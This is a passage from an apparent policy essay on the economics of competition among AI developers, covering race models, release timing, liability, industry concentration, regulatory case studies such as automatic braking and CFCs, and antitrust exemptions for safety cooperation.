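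More surprisingly, firms race to reach AGI even when their number exceeds a critical market size, above which reaching it has negative expected value. Below that size, each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

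In an invented example, a firm gains 100 if it reaches AGI safely and loses 300 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the risk of catastrophe is 30%, winning is worth 70 − 90 = −20. But if the firm drops out and a rival wins with the same risk, the firm gets −90. It would therefore rather win, even though every firm would be better off if nobody reached AGI. At a risk of 20%, winning would be worth 80 − 60 = 20. The value of winning falls to zero at a risk of 25%, and in the model, the growing number of firms pushes the risk past such a point.

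This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep investing billions in it. A rule that applied to every developer would let them slow down without losing to a rival, so they may want one for selfish reasons.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical size, because firms can put more into both speed and safety, but more dangerous if the number is above it. A government that limited access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms.

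Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help in some circumstances, and so can a cautious public project or a firm that credibly commits to going slower. That firm's rivals then have less need for speed and should slow down too. In the earlier example of ten firms, by contrast, a firm that spent more on safety gave the others a reason to spend less.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result by a different method.

 

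That 2025 paper describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expected losses. It proposes liability as a way out. In the example above, suppose the firm that causes a catastrophe loses a further 300 beyond what everyone loses. At a risk of 30%, winning then carries an additional expected loss of 90, more than the 70 a winner can expect to gain, so each firm would rather let a rival win. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but a developer cannot tell in advance whether an unsafe release would lead to extinction or to an accident after which courts still function. The paper therefore argues that the threat of damages can deter both.

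The result about the number of firms depends on the total pool of resources being fixed. If investors gave a merged firm more or less money than they had given the separate firms, the effect on safety could differ. Nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe well enough to say whether the AI industry is above or below the critical size.

### Whether two rivals are worse than ten

Polborn, one of the three researchers behind the model of speed and safety, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, each developer decides how much freedom to give its technology. More freedom makes the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends on the developer that restrains its technology least, so this is a weakest-link problem. Loosening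 restraints has no direct cost.

If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and stronger technology improves a developer's chances by an amount that depends on a number α. With two developers, the one whose technology is 10% stronger is 1.3 times as likely to win as its rival when α is 3, and 17 times as likely when α is 30.

A developer with tighter restraints than its rivals gives up strength without lowering the risk, so all developers end up equally restrained. If the risk rises in a straight line as restraints loosen, the chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is

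1 / (1 + N(N + π)/((N − 1)απ)),

where N is the number of developers and π is the value of the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe. The table takes a prize worth a tenth of that loss.

| Developers | Risk when α = 3 | Risk when α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 4 | 5% | 35% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

In this model, a single developer would take no risk, because it wins the prize anyway. Safety is worst with two developers. With more than two, each has less reason to take risks, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe would be just as bad for each of them.

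An additional developer is harmless only if it is no more eager to win than the others, because the most reckless developer determines the outcome. With α at 30, adding a third developer like the first two lowers the risk from 42% to 39%, but adding one that values the prize twice as much raises it to 56%. New entrants could well be more eager to win, because a firm that cares less about catastrophe has less reason to stay out. There is also a worse stable outcome, in which every developer abandons restraint because the others have.

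Polborn's two results differ because firms face different trade-offs. In the 2025 model, firms can loosen restraints without using any resources, but they gain less from doing so when they have more rivals. In the 2026 model, firms divide limited resources between safety and speed, and more rivals lead them to shift resources towards speed. The 2025 model is closer to a decision about how much an AI agent may do without human approval, and the 2026 model to a decision about how many engineers work on safety. A merger could therefore lead firms to assign more engineers to safety but also to let AI agents do more without approval, unless it left a single developer.

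### Choosing when to release

The last model, in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), concerns when firms release a product. Two identical firms have a product that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, or test it privately for one period and then decide whether to release it. A release shows for certain whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one, so the harm lasts only one period. A private test may miss the danger. Liability makes the firm pay for only part of any harm.

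A first-mover advantage and correlated risks create the pressure to release early. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. User data may improve its model, it may use that model to help write the next one, and customers may not want to teach a new AI agent their habits. The two products' risks are correlated because developers build them in similar ways, so if one is safe, the other is more likely to be safe.

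Suppose a safe product earns $1 billion per period if it has no competitors, an unsafe one costs its maker $1 billion, and the chance that a product is unsafe is 55%. Releasing the product now loses $100 million on average. If tests are perfect, the firms would earn the most in total by waiting.

But a head start has value if both products turn out to be safe. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are safe is about 33%. The head start's value is this chance multiplied by the extra market share.

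| First mover's later share | Value of a head start | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $33 million | Both wait |
| 75% | $82 million | Both wait, or both release |
| 90% | $130 million | Both release |

In the last row, each firm releases early regardless of what the other does. Choi and colleagues call it a race to the bottom when both firms release early even though their combined earnings would be higher if neither did. In the middle row, fear of missing out drives the race. A firm that releases early alone bears the whole expected loss of $100 million, which is more than the head start is worth. If its rival also releases early, the two split the market and the expected loss. Each firm's share of the loss is then $50 million, which makes releasing early worthwhile.

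The race is more likely when the firms' risks are correlated, because a firm gains from being ahead of a rival only if the rival will also have a safe product to sell. If the risks are independent, the chance that both products are safe is only 20%, and the head start in the last row is worth $81 million instead of $130 million.

Correlation can also have the opposite effect when tests are imperfect. Suppose the products share all their faults, so either both are safe or neither is. The chance that they are unsafe is 59%, a test catches 80% of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. If one firm releases now, the other can learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens.

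| What happens in the first period | Releasing firm's profit | Waiting firm's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm releases | $66 million | $164 million | $230 million |
| Both wait | None releases | $99 million each | $198 million |

The two firms combined would be better off if one went first, but whichever did would lose $33 million, so both wait. Each is trying to free ride on its rival's experiment, and the economists call the result insufficient entry.

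Spending on safety is too low only from the firms' point of view. In this example, an early release has a 59% chance of causing a catastrophe, while waiting lowers the chance that an unsafe product reaches the public to 21%. If the harm to society is very large and the two periods count about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. The free riding that reduces spending on safety can therefore delay a dangerous product.

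Choi and his co-authors propose a separate remedy for each of the two gaps in the formula. Liability can bring the industry's interests into line with society's. It need not cover the whole harm, because the firm receives only part of the benefit. If a catastrophe would cost society $100 billion and consumers gain $4 for every $1 of profit, the right liability is a fifth of the harm, or $20 billion. Weaker first-mover advantages and more varied technology would bring each firm's interests closer to the industry's. Where governments can't change those conditions, the economists think direct rules on risky releases may be justified.

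The firms in this model do not choose how much to invest in safety, so the model shows how competition affects release dates but not safety budgets. It includes only two firms, so it cannot show whether adding a third would help. It also assumes that developers can withdraw an unsafe product. After an irreversible accident, they would have no second period in which to apply what they had learned.

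### What a concentrated industry could make worse

A single developer is under no pressure to race, but it also can't lose customers to a rival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that fierce competition will induce considerable safety spending for many types of accident, and notes that a race can produce too much or too little safety research, depending on the return on that research. Cigarette makers, for example, competed to lower tar until an agreement stopped them from advertising the reductions.

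As a rough guide, the formula implies that four equal firms would need to recover three quarters of their safety spending through sales won from careless rivals to provide 19 in total, as much as a single firm that recovered nothing. Customers might reward firms that well for making chatbots less rude or more reliable, but they are unlikely to do so for safeguards against a catastrophe. Concentration may therefore make everyday products worse while making catastrophes less likely.

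Having few developers also means that many users depend on the same models. Choi and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review supported by 30 governments, which lists market concentration and single points of failure among the risks of AI. If ten hospitals used ten unrelated systems, each with a 5% chance of a serious fault, the chance of all ten failing at once would be tiny. If they all used the same system, it would be 5%. Having ten developers doesn't protect against this if they all build on the same methods and data, so variety in technology matters more here than the number of companies.

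A government also can't decide by itself how many developers there are. It might persuade its four developers to merge, but a foreign developer with a very small stake in safety could stay outside. In the weakest-link case, protection would still fall to the foreign firm's level, which could be zero. In Polborn's model, the foreign firm would determine how reckless both firms were if it was more eager to win than the merged firm.

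*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that a country must race whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize and underestimate the dangers, and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. If so, restraint at home could slow a foreign developer, much as a credible commitment slows rivals in the model of speed and safety. This would work only if the foreign government could see the restraint and believed it was real.

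Choi and colleagues favour public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because cheap alternatives reduce the reward for being first. But their analysis depends on developers being able to recall an unsafe model, and a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Open models might therefore make the race less intense while making its mistakes harder to reverse.

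The number of developers may also fall without any policy. Choi and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computing power used for the most capable models grew about tenfold a year for a decade. Rising costs reduce the number of developers a market can support.

### Evidence from actual releases

No one has yet been able to check all of the models' predictions about release decisions. In late 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cited a growing number of reports that leading firms had rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence that firms neglect catastrophic risks. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic and wrote in a public letter that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Choi and colleagues quote the letter to suggest that even a developer known for its commitment to safety faces such pressure.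 But Sharma also saw the problem in himself and in wider society, and the passage they quote doesn't mention a rival or a release.

Rushed safety tests are consistent with all of the race models, so they cannot show which is right. They also provide little evidence of how the number of developers affects spending on safety, because the leading developers all compete in one market and there is no similar market with fewer or more developers to compare it with.

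Researchers could also learn from the timing of releases. In the model of Choi and his co-authors, a rival's release makes a firm hurry if the firm's own tests are more informative than watching the rival, and can make it wait if they are less informative. Researchers could test this if developers published when they started and finished testing each model. They could then see whether tests became shorter after a rival announced a release, and whether this effect changed when a developer left the race or a new one caught up. They would have to account for better testing tools, which also shorten tests, and for developers that hurry because they have found little to worry about.

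## How a concentrated industry changes the politics of regulation

The number of firms may also affect how long a voluntary standard lasts before a law replaces it. A few large firms can easily agree on a standard and lobby to keep it voluntary, but a government also finds it easier to write a law for a few firms and check that they obey it.

### How a few firms hold off a law

A voluntary standard best protects an industry from legislation when almost every company has joined, because Malhotra and colleagues found that people lose the most interest in a law at that point. Full membership is more likely with few firms. If each firm has a 95% chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that all join is 81% for four firms, 36% for 20 and less than 1% for 100. In September 2026, just three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American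 stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Lobbying is also easier to fund in a concentrated industry. If a law would cost an industry of four equal firms $100 million a year, each firm would save $25 million by stopping it, and might hire lobbyists even if the other three did nothing. If the same cost were split equally among 400 firms, each would save only $250,000 and would rather let someone else pay.

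A few firms may also employ most of the people who understand the technology. An agency that depends on them for information may come to see the industry's problems as the industry does. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when an agency serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may hear one side of the argument every day or hope to work for a company later. An agency that supervises many firms can learn from their disagreements, as smokers learned about tar when cigarette makers attacked each other's brands. An agency that supervises only three has much less to compare if they agree on what to tell it.

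### Why a few firms are also easy to regulate

An agency that supervises only four firms can put inspectors in all of them, and a legislature can question all four chief executives in one morning. If concentration makes enforcement cheaper, a regulator should be more willing to impose a law. In Egorov and Harstad's waiting game, a firm that faces a willing regulator restrains itself sooner, so concentration may bring some restraint sooner but make it less likely that the restraint starts as a law.

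A firm that does not follow the standard is also easier to spot in an industry of only four firms. The other three can put pressure on it, which helps the standard survive. But if the pressure fails, a quarter of the industry may be outside the standard, and the industry can no longer claim that every firm has joined.

Finally, a large firm may want a law that binds its rivals. The firm's reasons affect what kind of law it asks for.

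### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs more. The rivals then charge more or sell less, and the market price rises. The firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does, as long as it keeps its customers.

Suppose a new law requires every firm to pay $40 million a year for audits. A leader that sells 80 million units pays 50 cents per unit, while a small rival that sells 4 million pays $10. If small firms leave the market and the price rises by $1, the leader earns an additional $40 million a year after paying for the audits. If the price rises by only 30 cents, the leader loses $16 million.

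David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made this argument when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules in November 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes Sacks calling the rules "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that developers of small custom models cannot. The article adds that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that people can download and alter.

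The theory is often right about who gains from a rule, but a firm that gains may have asked for the rule for another reason. One such reason, which Bueno de Mesquita described to UChicago Harris, is to ease the pressure to keep up with rivals. A firm with that motive would accept a rule that costs it as much as it costs its rivals, while a firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs would not.

A better test is therefore whether the firm supports an exemption for small developers. If it does, it gives up most of the advantage in the audit example. If it opposes the exemption, it may want that advantage, but it may also be concerned about safety, because a small developer can be the least safe in the industry.

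Firms may also have mixed motives. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, told Tom's Hardware that many views on AI safety are "very genuinely held", but that commercial considerations also matter (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). OpenAI and Anthropic face competition from cheaper open-weight models, which a Mozilla report estimated were only about four months behind the leading closed American models.

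The theory also doesn't explain why firms change their minds about wanting a law. A large firm can always spread fixed costs over more sales than a small one can, so if that were its only reason for wanting a law, it should have wanted one from the start.

### Twenty carmakers and automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Twenty carmakers, which sold nearly all new cars in the United States, promised in March 2016 to make it standard on almost every model by September 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, helped broker the pledge and said the pledge would bring the technology to buyers up to three years sooner than a rule could. Consumer groups had asked for a binding rule in January 2016, but NHTSA refused a year later, partly because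 of the pledge.

The carmakers largely kept their promise. By the end of 2023, each of the 20 had fitted the brakes to at least 95% of its vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. But the pledge set a low standard for the brakes. A car could pass if it slowed by 10 miles per hour in a test at 12 or 25 miles per hour, and it didn't have to detect pedestrians.

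In November 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to set minimum performance standards. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes the rule that followed in May 2024, which requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Most makers had until September 2029 to comply. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

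The carmakers' association petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, and the agency made only small changes. In January 2025 the association sued, and the following month the court suspended the case at the government's request while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). The agency cited tests in which 2025 models performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

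This may be capture, or the agency may have learned that its deadline was unrealistic. The association had warned that carmakers might stop selling some models. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency now worries that makers will be unable to certify some vehicles and so unable to sell them. When nearly every carmaker says it can't comply, a government that enforces the rule anyway risks leaving buyers with few or no new cars. Results for each model would help show which explanation is right, because a single affordable car that passed would show that the standard is achievable.

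The theory of raising rivals' costs explains little here because the 20 carmakers faced similar costs and fought the rule through their shared association. Their pledge probably delayed a rule, but it may still have been worth having because it put basic automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars more than five years before the rule's original deadline.

### Four grocers in Australia

Australia's food and grocery code covers fair dealing rather than safety, but it is a rare case in which a voluntary code and a mandatory one have applied to the same firms. Supermarkets and their suppliers negotiated the code, and the government gave it legal form in 2015. It restricted practices such as retroactively changing a supply contract. Supermarkets could choose whether to join. The competition regulator could take those that joined to court for breaking the code, but could not seek a fine.

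Aldi, Coles, Woolworths and the wholesaler Metcash had joined the voluntary code by 2024. Coles and Woolworths alone made about two thirds of the country's supermarket sales. A government review in 2018 recommended keeping the code voluntary. In 2024 a second review, by the former minister Craig Emerson, found it wasn't working, largely because suppliers were afraid to complain. A food maker that sells half its output to one supermarket may choose to lose some money on a contract rather than lose the customer.

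Concentration therefore helped the code last, even without lobbying, by making failures hard to document. The people who knew about them depended on the firms responsible. In a market with 30 supermarkets, a smaller supplier could have complained about one and sold to the others.

In December 2024 the government made the code mandatory from 1 April 2025 and added fines that can exceed A$10 million. The code applied to supermarket businesses with annual revenue above A$5 billion, which at the time meant the same four companies. They had already joined voluntarily, so the new law's value lies in its fines and in better protection for people who complain.

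Woolworths said during Emerson's review that it supported a mandatory code, but wanted it to cover foreign competitors such as Amazon and Costco. This fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, although a company that already expected a law would also want its competitors to share the burden. The government did not lower the threshold to include those competitors, so even the largest firm in a concentrated industry can fail to get the part of a law that would hurt its rivals.

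### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Five American companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, produced about half of the American total and a quarter of the world's.

In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but in 1980 the producers and their customers formed an alliance to oppose further limits. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes when regulation looked less likely.

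In September 1986 the alliance and DuPont announced their support for international limits on CFC production. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, committing to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont's chief executive still told senators that the evidence did not justify larger cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. In August the United States issued a regulation to carry out the protocol.

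The best-known explanation for DuPont's change of mind is that limits on CFCs would raise its rivals' costs. CFCs were cheap and many companies could make them, while substitutes needed expensive research that DuPont could afford better than most. Limits would also make the remaining CFCs scarce and more valuable. The American government allocated production rights based on each company's 1986 output, which kept newcomers out. Congress later taxed CFCs, partly to recover the producers' windfall.

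But in 1986 DuPont had no substitutes ready for most uses and said they would take about five years. British scientists had also reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and a lawsuit by environmentalists had put pressure on the American government to decide whether to regulate CFCs. A law in the United States alone would have put American producers at a disadvantage to European ones, so DuPont may have supported worldwide limits to keep its costs level with its rivals'. The resulting advantage may have been a bonus. DuPont's resistance to deeper cuts until March 1988 also fits badly with a plan to drive weaker rivals out of the market.

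| | Automatic braking | Australian groceries | CFCs in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Voluntary commitment | March 2016 | 2015 | 1975, by DuPont alone |
| Binding rule | Statute in November 2021, regulation in May 2024 | December 2024 | August 1988, after a ban on most spray cans in 1978 |
| Life of the commitment | 5 years 8 months to the statute, about 8 years to the regulation | Just under 10 years | About 13 years |
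| Phase-in | 5 years 4 months, or 7 years 4 months if NHTSA adopts its proposal | Under 4 months | Under a year for the first limits |
| Leading firms | Opposed the regulation | Accepted it, but wanted it to cover more rivals | Opposed limits until 1986, then supported them |

### When antitrust law gets in the way

Firms might be able to ease a race without a statute by agreeing on common limits, but the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release fewer products looks like one. Having a good motive may not excuse the agreement. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

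Regulators have reason for this suspicion, since firms need to meet to agree on more safety and can use those meetings to limit it instead. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that European carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required, for which the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

Concentration makes the legal problem worse. Under American guidelines in force until December 2024, the authorities would rarely challenge a joint project among competitors that together had no more than 20% of the market. Three companies that dominate an industry would have exceeded that limit. The authorities then withdrew the guidelines, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July 2026 that they were still working on new ones. A voluntary standard is most likely to forestall a law when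 nearly every company has joined, but such broad participation also makes the agreement hardest to defend if it restricts output.

The carmakers' braking pledge largely avoided this problem because it added a feature to cars. The antitrust risk depends on what competitors agree to do. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that sharing technical information about attacks or weaknesses is unlikely to cause trouble, and that a 2014 policy statement by the American authorities said the same about sharing information on cyberattacks. Agreeing on when to release a model, or how fast to develop the next one, is much riskier.

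Two statutes already offer some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and limits damages for projects registered with the government. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that the Act would only partly protect an agreed slowdown. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that this law was due to expire on 11 December 2026 and that the House had voted to extend it to 2035.

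### Proposals for AI developers in 2026

Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action could deter AI developers from testing models together or pooling resources. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety and slow down together. But according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. The two positions are compatible if the lobbyist meant only safety talks and Amodei also had an agreed slowdown in mind.

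The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), a bill by a Democratic and a Republican senator, would cover both. It would exempt cooperation against a list of serious risks, including help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system.

Suppose three developers find that their newest models can help design a virus, and agree to hold them back for 90 days. Under the bill, they would first have to write to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describing the risk and the planned delay, but they would not have to wait for permission. If a customer later sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk, with any other purpose playing at most an insubstantial part. They might lose this protection if they also used the delay to sell off old models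 at a higher price. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the delay by showing that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall, for example by helping a hostile country catch up.

The bill would keep the developers' letter secret from the public. This protects details that could help an attacker, but it gives customers and smaller rivals less chance of discovering an abuse. The exemption would only permit an agreement, and each developer might still gain by breaking it. The bill provides no penalty for a developer that releases its model on day 30. If other developers punished it by jointly refusing to do business with it, they could be breaking antitrust law again.

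American officials were wary of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading firms from challengers. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts mostly opposed an exemption, but many would have welcomed guidance from the authorities. Guidance is easier to update than a statute, but it can't prevent private lawsuits.

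Some lawyers think developers could slow down without breaking existing law if they described their aims differently. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that developers had limited their options by talking about a slowdown. He said they could instead have written common safety tests, with any delay as a side effect. This seems sensible if the tests are real, but if every developer's test took the same 90 days, a court might suspect that the delay was the purpose.

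Supporters tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that an unnamed source told Bloomberg in September that this had already happened, but *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes only an attempt. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) indicates that Congress had still not settled the bill's final contents by 1 December.

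If Congress refuses an antitrust exemption, AI developers that want common limits have more reason to ask for a statute, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another. This is partly why cigarette makers accepted a statute that took their advertisements off television. Voluntary standards in AI could therefore last longer with an exemption than under strict antitrust enforcement.

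### Whether concentration changes the timing

Concentration has no predictable net effect on how soon a law arrives. The number of firms had no clear relation to the response lag among the six replaced standards compared earlier, and the three cases here show no clear pattern either. Twenty carmakers got a statute in less than six years, while four grocers kept a voluntary code for nearly ten.

Grocery codes in other countries offer a rough check because they regulate similar conduct by similar firms. Britain has had a binding code for its largest supermarket chains since 2010, New Zealand since 2023 and Australia since 2025. New Zealand's market is the most concentrated of the three and Britain's the least, so the countries didn't adopt codes in order of concentration. Three countries are too few to rule out a modest effect of concentration, and Britain's earlier competition inquiries could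 explain why it acted first.

Concentration has a clearer effect on how a standard fails. Hundreds of railroads ignored the coupler standard, and some furniture makers sold chests that failed a weak test. The 20 carmakers and four grocers all joined their standards, but the brakes could still be weak and the grocers' suppliers were afraid to complain. A legislature that judges a concentrated industry by how many firms have signed is therefore likely to miss such problems. It would learn more by testing products and giving suppliers and employees a safe way to report problems.

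Concentration also makes the timing of a law depend more on what one or two companies want. DuPont's change of position removed much of the American opposition to limits on CFCs within weeks, which no single railroad could have done for couplers. To predict when such a law will pass, it helps to know whether the leading firm has a substitute to sell, expects a worse law elsewhere or faces rivals that the rule would not cover, all of which are hard to infer from the number of firms.

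## Choosing when to legislate

A legislature can decide when to start writing a law, but not when a leading firm will stop opposing it. If it acts early, it knows little about the technology and may require the wrong things. If it acts late, people may already have suffered irreversible harm, or the industry may have become strong enough to block the law.

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and many writers now call it the Collingridge dilemma. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) calls it the double-bind problem: nobody can predict a technology's effects until they happen, and by then the technology is hard or impossible to control. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of chatbots in secondary schools,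 which may be impossible to remove by the time it is clear that they harm learning.

Mistakes in a law can last too. *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI* argues that the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law on environmental reviews that took effect in 1970, held back the economy almost from the start, and that lawmakers did little to fix it for decades. The Act's supporters would dispute that, but few would claim that Congress corrects its laws quickly.

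Waiting is useful if it keeps a choice open until better information arrives, a benefit economists call option value. Both sides of the debate can appeal to it. A government that delays the law can still choose what to require, and one that delays the technology, which usually takes a law, can still choose whether to have it at all.

### A break-even example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an accident with a new technology would do $200 billion of damage, and a law would prevent $50 billion of it. If the legislature passes the law now, there is a 40% chance that a design error, such as requiring a useless test, will cost $3 billion. Another year of study would remove that chance.

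Waiting a year is worth 40% of $3 billion, or $1.2 billion. Its expected cost is $50 billion times p, the probability of an accident during that year. The two are equal when p = 1.2/50 = 2.4%. A legislature that considers only expected costs should wait if the annual risk is below 2.4% and act if it is above.

The answer depends on how much the legislature learns during the year. If study only reduced the chance of an error from 40% to 30%, waiting would be worth $0.3 billion and the break-even risk would be 0.6%. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to wait only if someone is working to reduce it.

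So far we have assumed that the legislature can pass a law as soon as it wants one. Suppose instead that the response lag is two years, as it was after the 2003 blackout, and that the annual risk doubles every year. To enact the law when the risk reaches 2.4%, the legislature has to start when the risk is 0.6%. If it starts at 2.4%, the law arrives when the risk is 9.6%, and going without its protection for those two years has an expected cost of about $3.5 billion. If the law also needs a one-year phase-in, the legislature should start at 0.3%.

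The lag is a reason to start drafting sooner, and starting doesn't commit anyone to passing the bill. The legislature can begin at 0.6%, keep studying, and use what it learns to change or drop the bill before the final vote.

The example also assumes that both kinds of damage are temporary. Suppose the accident does $200 billion of damage every year from then on, as might happen if criminals copied a dangerous AI model that nobody could recall. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent annual loss is worth 20 times the annual amount, so the law would prevent damage worth $1 trillion. But a design error may also be permanent if the legislature never corrects it, and waiting would then be worth $24 billion instead of $1.2 billion.

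| Break-even annual risk | Design error lasts a year | Design error is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Accident damage lasts a year | 2.4% | 48% |
| Accident damage is permanent | 0.12% | 2.4% |

Irreversible harm is a strong reason to legislate early if the law is easy to correct. If the harm and the law are equally hard to reverse, irreversibility doesn't change the break-even risk.

In the lower left cell, where the lag is two years and the risk doubles every year, the legislature would have to start legislating when the risk reaches 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. Nobody can tell a risk of 0.03% from one of 0.3% for an accident that has never happened. A legislature that fears irreversible harm therefore can't wait for a measurement showing that the risk has passed a threshold.

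Delay may also make the law harder to pass. In the earlier case of temporary damage, if the annual risk is steady at 1%, waiting a year is worth a net $0.7 billion. But the law would save $0.5 billion a year, or about $10 billion over time, so waiting would not be worthwhile if it gave the industry even a 7% chance of blocking the law for good.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In the example, the legislature learns about the law during the year. Several economic models instead describe how people learn about the technology and what a government should do in the meantime.

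Acemoglu and Lensman study a technology that improves faster than the one it replaces but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If one does come, some industries will be unable to switch back to the old technology. An industry should therefore adopt the new technology only when the immediate annual gain is greater than

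μ × λ × η × L,

where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the annual rate at which a disaster would then strike, η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back, and L is what it loses in the long run if it is stuck.

In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries that adopt the technology could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%. The best policy is to start with the industries where the technology could do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. This takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption should be slower in the second case because a more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster, and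 when benefits grow quickly, a few years of delay matter little by comparison. If the damage in an industry would be smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth calls for faster adoption instead.

Firms that bear only part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too early, so the government needs to restrict adoption at first and relax the restrictions later. Legislatures usually do the opposite, leaving a new industry alone and tightening the rules after an accident.

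But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers what happens if people discover harms only through use. In his two-period model, if a technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the share of possible users who adopt it in the first period. If a quarter of them do, the chance is 25%.

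Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, but also does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, and both periods count equally. The table applies Gans's model to these invented numbers.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best first-period use if nobody can learn | If people learn from use and can stop | If people learn from use but cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | 67% |
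| 27% | None | Full | 45% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

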